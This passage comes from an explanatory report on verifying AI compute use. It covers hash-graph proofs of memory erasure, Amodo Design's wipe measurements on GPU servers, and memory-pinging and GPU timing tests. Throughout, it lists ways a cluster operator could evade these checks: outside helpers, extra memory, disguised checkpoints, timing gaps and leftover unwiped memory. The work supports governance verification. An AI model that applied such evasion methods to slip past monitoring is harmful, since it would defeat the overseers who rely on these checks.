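A simple chain, in which each number is the hash of the one before, doesn't meet this condition. A cheater could keep every tenth number, free 90 percent of the memory, and rebuild any missing number with at most nine hashes. At the speed Amodo Design measured on a server processor, nine hashes take about a fifth of a microsecond.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, arrange the hashes in a graph that has no such shortcuts. Each node has a label, which is the hash of the node's number and the labels of the nodes that lead into it:

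label(v) = H( v ‖ label(v₁) ‖ … ‖ label(v_d) )

The device computes the labels of the whole graph but stores only a selected set. The graph is depth-robust, so long chains remain whichever labels a cheater keeps. In a graph with 65,536 stored labels, a cheater who keeps only 60,000 labels of any kind is missing at least 5,536 of the required ones. Rebuilding each missing label takes a chain of at least 65,536 hashes, and extra processors don't speed up the rebuilding because each hash needs the previous result.

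Bursuc and colleagues build the graph by repeated doubling. They start with a single node, and at each step they join two copies of the current graph through a connector, a network that can link any set of its inputs to any equally large set of its outputs by paths that never share a node. Removing some nodes therefore can't cut all the long routes from one copy to the other. In a graph that stores 2ⁿ labels, rebuilding a missing label takes chains of at least 2ⁿ hashes, but the device has to compute on the order of 2ⁿ × n² labels to produce the stored ones. It can do so almost entirely within the space that the stored labels will occupy, which matters because the wipe wouldn't cover any separate working space.

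In their worked example, the Verifier wants to clear at least 6 KB of malware from a device with 100 KB of memory. A cheater has 94 KB left for labels, so it passes each question with a probability of at most 94 percent, and 112 questions reduce its chance of success to one in a thousand. The same calculation for one 192 GB accelerator gives:

| Hidden data | Share of memory | Questions for a 99.9% chance of detection | Time at 1 millisecond each |
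|---|---|---|---|
| A 20 GB weight shard | 10.4% | 63 | 0.06 seconds |
| 1 GB | 0.5% | 1,323 | 1.3 seconds |
| A 55 MB adapter | 0.03% | About 24,100 | 24 seconds |

These numbers apply to a cheater that never guesses, either in its answers or in the hashes it computes. Bursuc and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for cheaters that may guess. With 65,536 labels of 256 bits and a limit of 40,900 hashes, each label counts for only about 225 bits, so the proof cannot rule out hidden data that takes up less than 12 percent of the memory, or 23 GB on the example chip. This gap is a limit of the proof, not a known way to cheat. Longer labels would shrink it, because the loss is about 31 bits per label regardless of length.

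### Help from a neighbouring machine

A cheater could also store the labels on another machine and fetch them when asked. Older protocols assumed that the device could not communicate with any other machine during the test. Bursuc and colleagues assume only that any other machine helping the device is too far away to answer in time, which is more realistic for a small device that an inspector can stand next to.

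The assumption that the Prover has no outside help is less realistic in a data centre. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a helper up to 100 km away could receive a request and reply within a one-millisecond limit. Another server in the same building is only microseconds away. The Verifier must therefore wipe every connected machine at the same time or unplug the ones it isn't wiping. Amodo Design makes the same point about disks, since a Prover that wiped two disks in turn could move its data from one to the other.

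The Verifier also has to know how much memory is installed. A Prover that secretly fitted 288 GB of HBM in place of 192 GB could fill the declared 192 GB and keep the other 96 GB for itself. Inspectors would have to open some machines to check.

### What Amodo Design measured

Until recently, researchers had tested these protocols mainly on very small devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven of them on three microcontrollers, erasing between 2 and 8 KB over Bluetooth, and found that none was best on every device. For the three protocols that account for distant helpers, they used 71 questions, enough to guarantee the erasure of 90 percent of the memory. Guaranteeing 99 percent would take hundreds. With the fastest hash function available, one of these protocols filled 8 KB in 0.6 seconds but took 7.2 seconds in total, mostly to send questions and answers.

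In 2026 Amodo Design tried the graph method on larger machines. It started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory as well as an attached solid-state drive. Much of the difficulty was in reaching the memory, because an operating system normally decides which physical addresses a program may use, moves data to disk when memory runs short, and stops programs that take too much. The engineers therefore built the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down Linux system that had no display drivers. The machine crashed when they misjudged which parts they could overwrite.

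The larger experiments used a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and a 32-core AMD processor. The engineers measured 40.9 million hashes a second on the processor. They assumed a round trip of one millisecond, long enough for a cheater to compute 40,900 hashes. In their version of the graph, γ must be a power of two, so they chose the next one up, 65,536.

That is a margin of only 1.6, which a Prover could overcome by secretly installing a faster hashing circuit. A larger graph would restore the margin with little extra work. The number of labels to compute per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so doubling γ would add about 13 percent to the work. A shorter time limit would also help. Amodo Design considers one millisecond a safe overestimate, because reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast switches add only microseconds.

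The size of the graph also determines how long a wipe takes. Filling 130 GiB from a single graph would require computing 9.1 trillion labels, over 2,000 for each one stored, which would take 61 hours at the measured speed. The engineers instead divided the memory into chunks, gave each chunk a smaller graph, and computed many chunks in parallel. They used different hash functions for host memory and HBM, each suited to the processor beside it, so that a GPU would be little help in rebuilding the host's labels.

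| Result | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 memory wiped | Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Measured |
| Hashing speed of the server processor | 40.9 million a second | Measured |
| Time to fill a 1 TB drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Round trip | 1 millisecond | Assumed |
| 130 GiB from a single graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the hashing speed |
| GB200 tray without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
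| GB200 tray with disks | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the 1 TB drive |
| Memory that escapes the wipe | Under 1 GiB | Expected |

Amodo Design's original calculation left out part of the requirement that every stored label be hard to rebuild. The table gives the corrected figures. Nobody has yet reported wiping a GB200 tray.

The drive was slow because manufacturers' rated speeds apply only to a small, fast part of a drive. The test drive was rated at 4,000 MB/s, but it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB/s after about 12 GiB had been written. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the 24 hours. Amodo Design is also considering data centres that keep their storage outside the trays, which would avoid the problem.

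The Verifier must also compute the labels that it plans to ask for. Dividing the memory into chunks reduces this work, since the Verifier can skip any chunk it won't test. With the chunks used for host memory, computing the labels for a thousand questions about different chunks would take roughly 14 minutes at the measured speed. The Verifier can do this before or during the wipe.

### How often a cluster could stop for a wipe

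A wipe interrupts all work on the machines involved. The table applies Amodo Design's estimates to the example cluster of 100,000 chips, assuming all trays are wiped in parallel. The last column shows how much computing a hidden job could do between wipes if it used the whole cluster at 40 percent of its rated speed.

| Time between wipes | Time lost without disks | Time lost with disks | Computing before the next wipe |
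|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | Not possible | 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 7 days | 0.4% | 14% | 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 3.3% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations |

On a tray without disks, a daily wipe would stop a hidden run before it reached the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The 3 percent overhead is within Petrie and Aarne's 5 percent guide for regulated developers. If the tray had a disk that wasn't wiped, the Prover could copy a half-trained model to it and continue the next day, so daily wipes make sense only for trays without disks.

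Inference would be disrupted least. The operator could send its users to other machines, disconnect a group of trays, wipe them and reload an approved model. The wipe would erase the key-value caches, so the chips would have to process any unfinished conversations again.

A training job that uses all the chips would have to stop completely. It would first save its weights and optimizer state (84 GB per chip in the earlier example) outside the wiped machines, then reload them afterwards. The Prover could carry hidden data through the wipe by disguising it as part of this checkpoint. The Verifier would therefore need a hash of the checkpoint from before the wipe, and would sometimes have to replay the training that produced the checkpoint.

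### Pinging memory in use

Cankaya describes a less disruptive test, memory pinging. The Verifier asks for a random piece of the data that the Prover says is in a particular memory, and times the answer. Ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, faster than any disk, so a slow answer suggests that the data was somewhere else. The chip can keep working during the test, because the Verifier asks about the declared weights and doesn't have to replace them with random numbers.

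The strength of this proof depends on which memories the Verifier can tell apart by timing. Cankaya groups memories into "response-time domains", within which response times differ too little for the probe to measure. If two neighbouring servers are in the same domain, either can answer for the other. This is a serious weakness for inference, where a thousand chips may hold identical weights, because one chip could answer every question while the other 999 ran something else.

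Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Earlier systems put the probe much closer. One used a SIM card inside the device because delays over the network varied too much, and another timed a GPU from a protected program on the same host. A data centre might need anything from a small change to the network taps to a separate probe for every server. Cankaya therefore treats pinging as an optional addition to the taps.

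### Residency and timing tests on GPUs

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested a version of pinging on an NVIDIA H100 with 96 GB of memory. They placed 60 GB of random data in HBM. At random moments, a challenger sent a fresh number, and the GPU had to return a hash that depended on both the number and the stored data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead, and the difference was easy to see in 550 runs.

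They then ran language models on the same GPU. A 48 GB version of Qwen2.5-72B didn't fit beside the test data, so some of the data moved to the host and the answers slowed down. Models of 2 and 9 GB fitted in the remaining 36 GB. A residency test can therefore rule out only models larger than the space it leaves free. The test data would have to fill more than 172 GB of the example chip to leave no room for a 20 GB shard, and the chip could then do little else. The method seems most useful for chips that the Prover declares idle.

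The test had a negligible effect on power use and on the speed of the models, apart from the memory it occupied. Monfared and colleagues drew the wait before each challenge uniformly from zero to 120 seconds, so the risk of a new challenge is lowest just after the previous one. A Prover that moved the data out for ten seconds at that point would be caught 8 percent of the time. The figure would be 15 percent if challenges still averaged one a minute but were equally likely in every second. Even at 8 percent, a Prover that tried this after every challenge would have a 99 percent chance of being caught within an hour.

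They also tested puzzles that take longer when the GPU is busy with other work. One required a long sequence of calculations, and another used the matrix units that do most of the computation in AI. The table shows the average times on an H100 and on a T4, an older and smaller GPU.

| Model running at the same time | Sequential puzzle on a T4 | Matrix puzzle on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
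| TinyLlama, 2 GB | 6.9 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 9 GB | 9.3 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Llama-2, 12 GB | 6.0 seconds | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB | Not tested | 4.7 seconds |

A delay shows that something else is running but not what it is. On the T4, the largest model caused the smallest delay, because the effect depends on which of the chip's circuits a model uses. A Prover could also pause its hidden job whenever a puzzle arrived. Running puzzles all the time would prevent this, but it increases power use and noticeably slows legitimate work.

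Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proof. They don't set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They also use small rounding differences to check which model of GPU produced an answer, but these can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. In a cluster of 100,000 identical chips, this check couldn't detect a neighbouring chip answering for the one being tested.

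### Combining wipes, taps and memory logs

Wipes are most useful when the two sides can't agree on a recorder, because the Verifier has to trust only its own clock and its knowledge of how much memory there is.

Suppose a Prover secretly trains a model on 10,000 of its chips for 12 hours. At the usual rate, the recorders will take about 500 snapshots. If the Prover has altered the chips so that they return a harmless model's weights, none of the 500 will reveal the secret model. The next wipe will still destroy that model unless the Prover moves it first. If the Prover sends it out through a tap, the tap will hash the traffic, and the Prover will have to account for that traffic later.

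Wipes miss a job that starts after one wipe and finishes before the next, but the logs' random snapshots may catch it.

| Where the Prover could keep a hidden model | What could expose or destroy it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Random snapshots or a wipe | Snapshots need a trusted recorder |
| Host memory | A wipe | Up to 1 GiB per tray may survive |
| Disks in the trays | A wipe lasting about a day | Spare capacity that the host can't overwrite |
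| Network switches | No tested method | Amodo Design lists wiping them as an open problem |
| Other machines in the building | Inspections, or taps if the model leaves | Results used only inside the building |
| An undeclared data centre | Nothing at the declared site | An accurate register of chips |

A wipe leaves little memory intact on one tray, but the total across a cluster is large. The example cluster's chips would fill 25,000 GB200 trays. If 1 GiB survived on each, up to 27 TB would remain unwiped, and a one-terabyte model would fit in the leftover space of only about 930 trays. A Prover couldn't use all of that space, because the operating system, drivers and wiping program occupy much of it. The Verifier would still need to check what is there, or restart the trays from software it has approved.

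None of these methods can find undeclared accelerators. Undeclared accelerators within range of the network can help a cheating cluster pass its wipe by storing the labels for it. Those located elsewhere can keep training while the declared chips pass every test.
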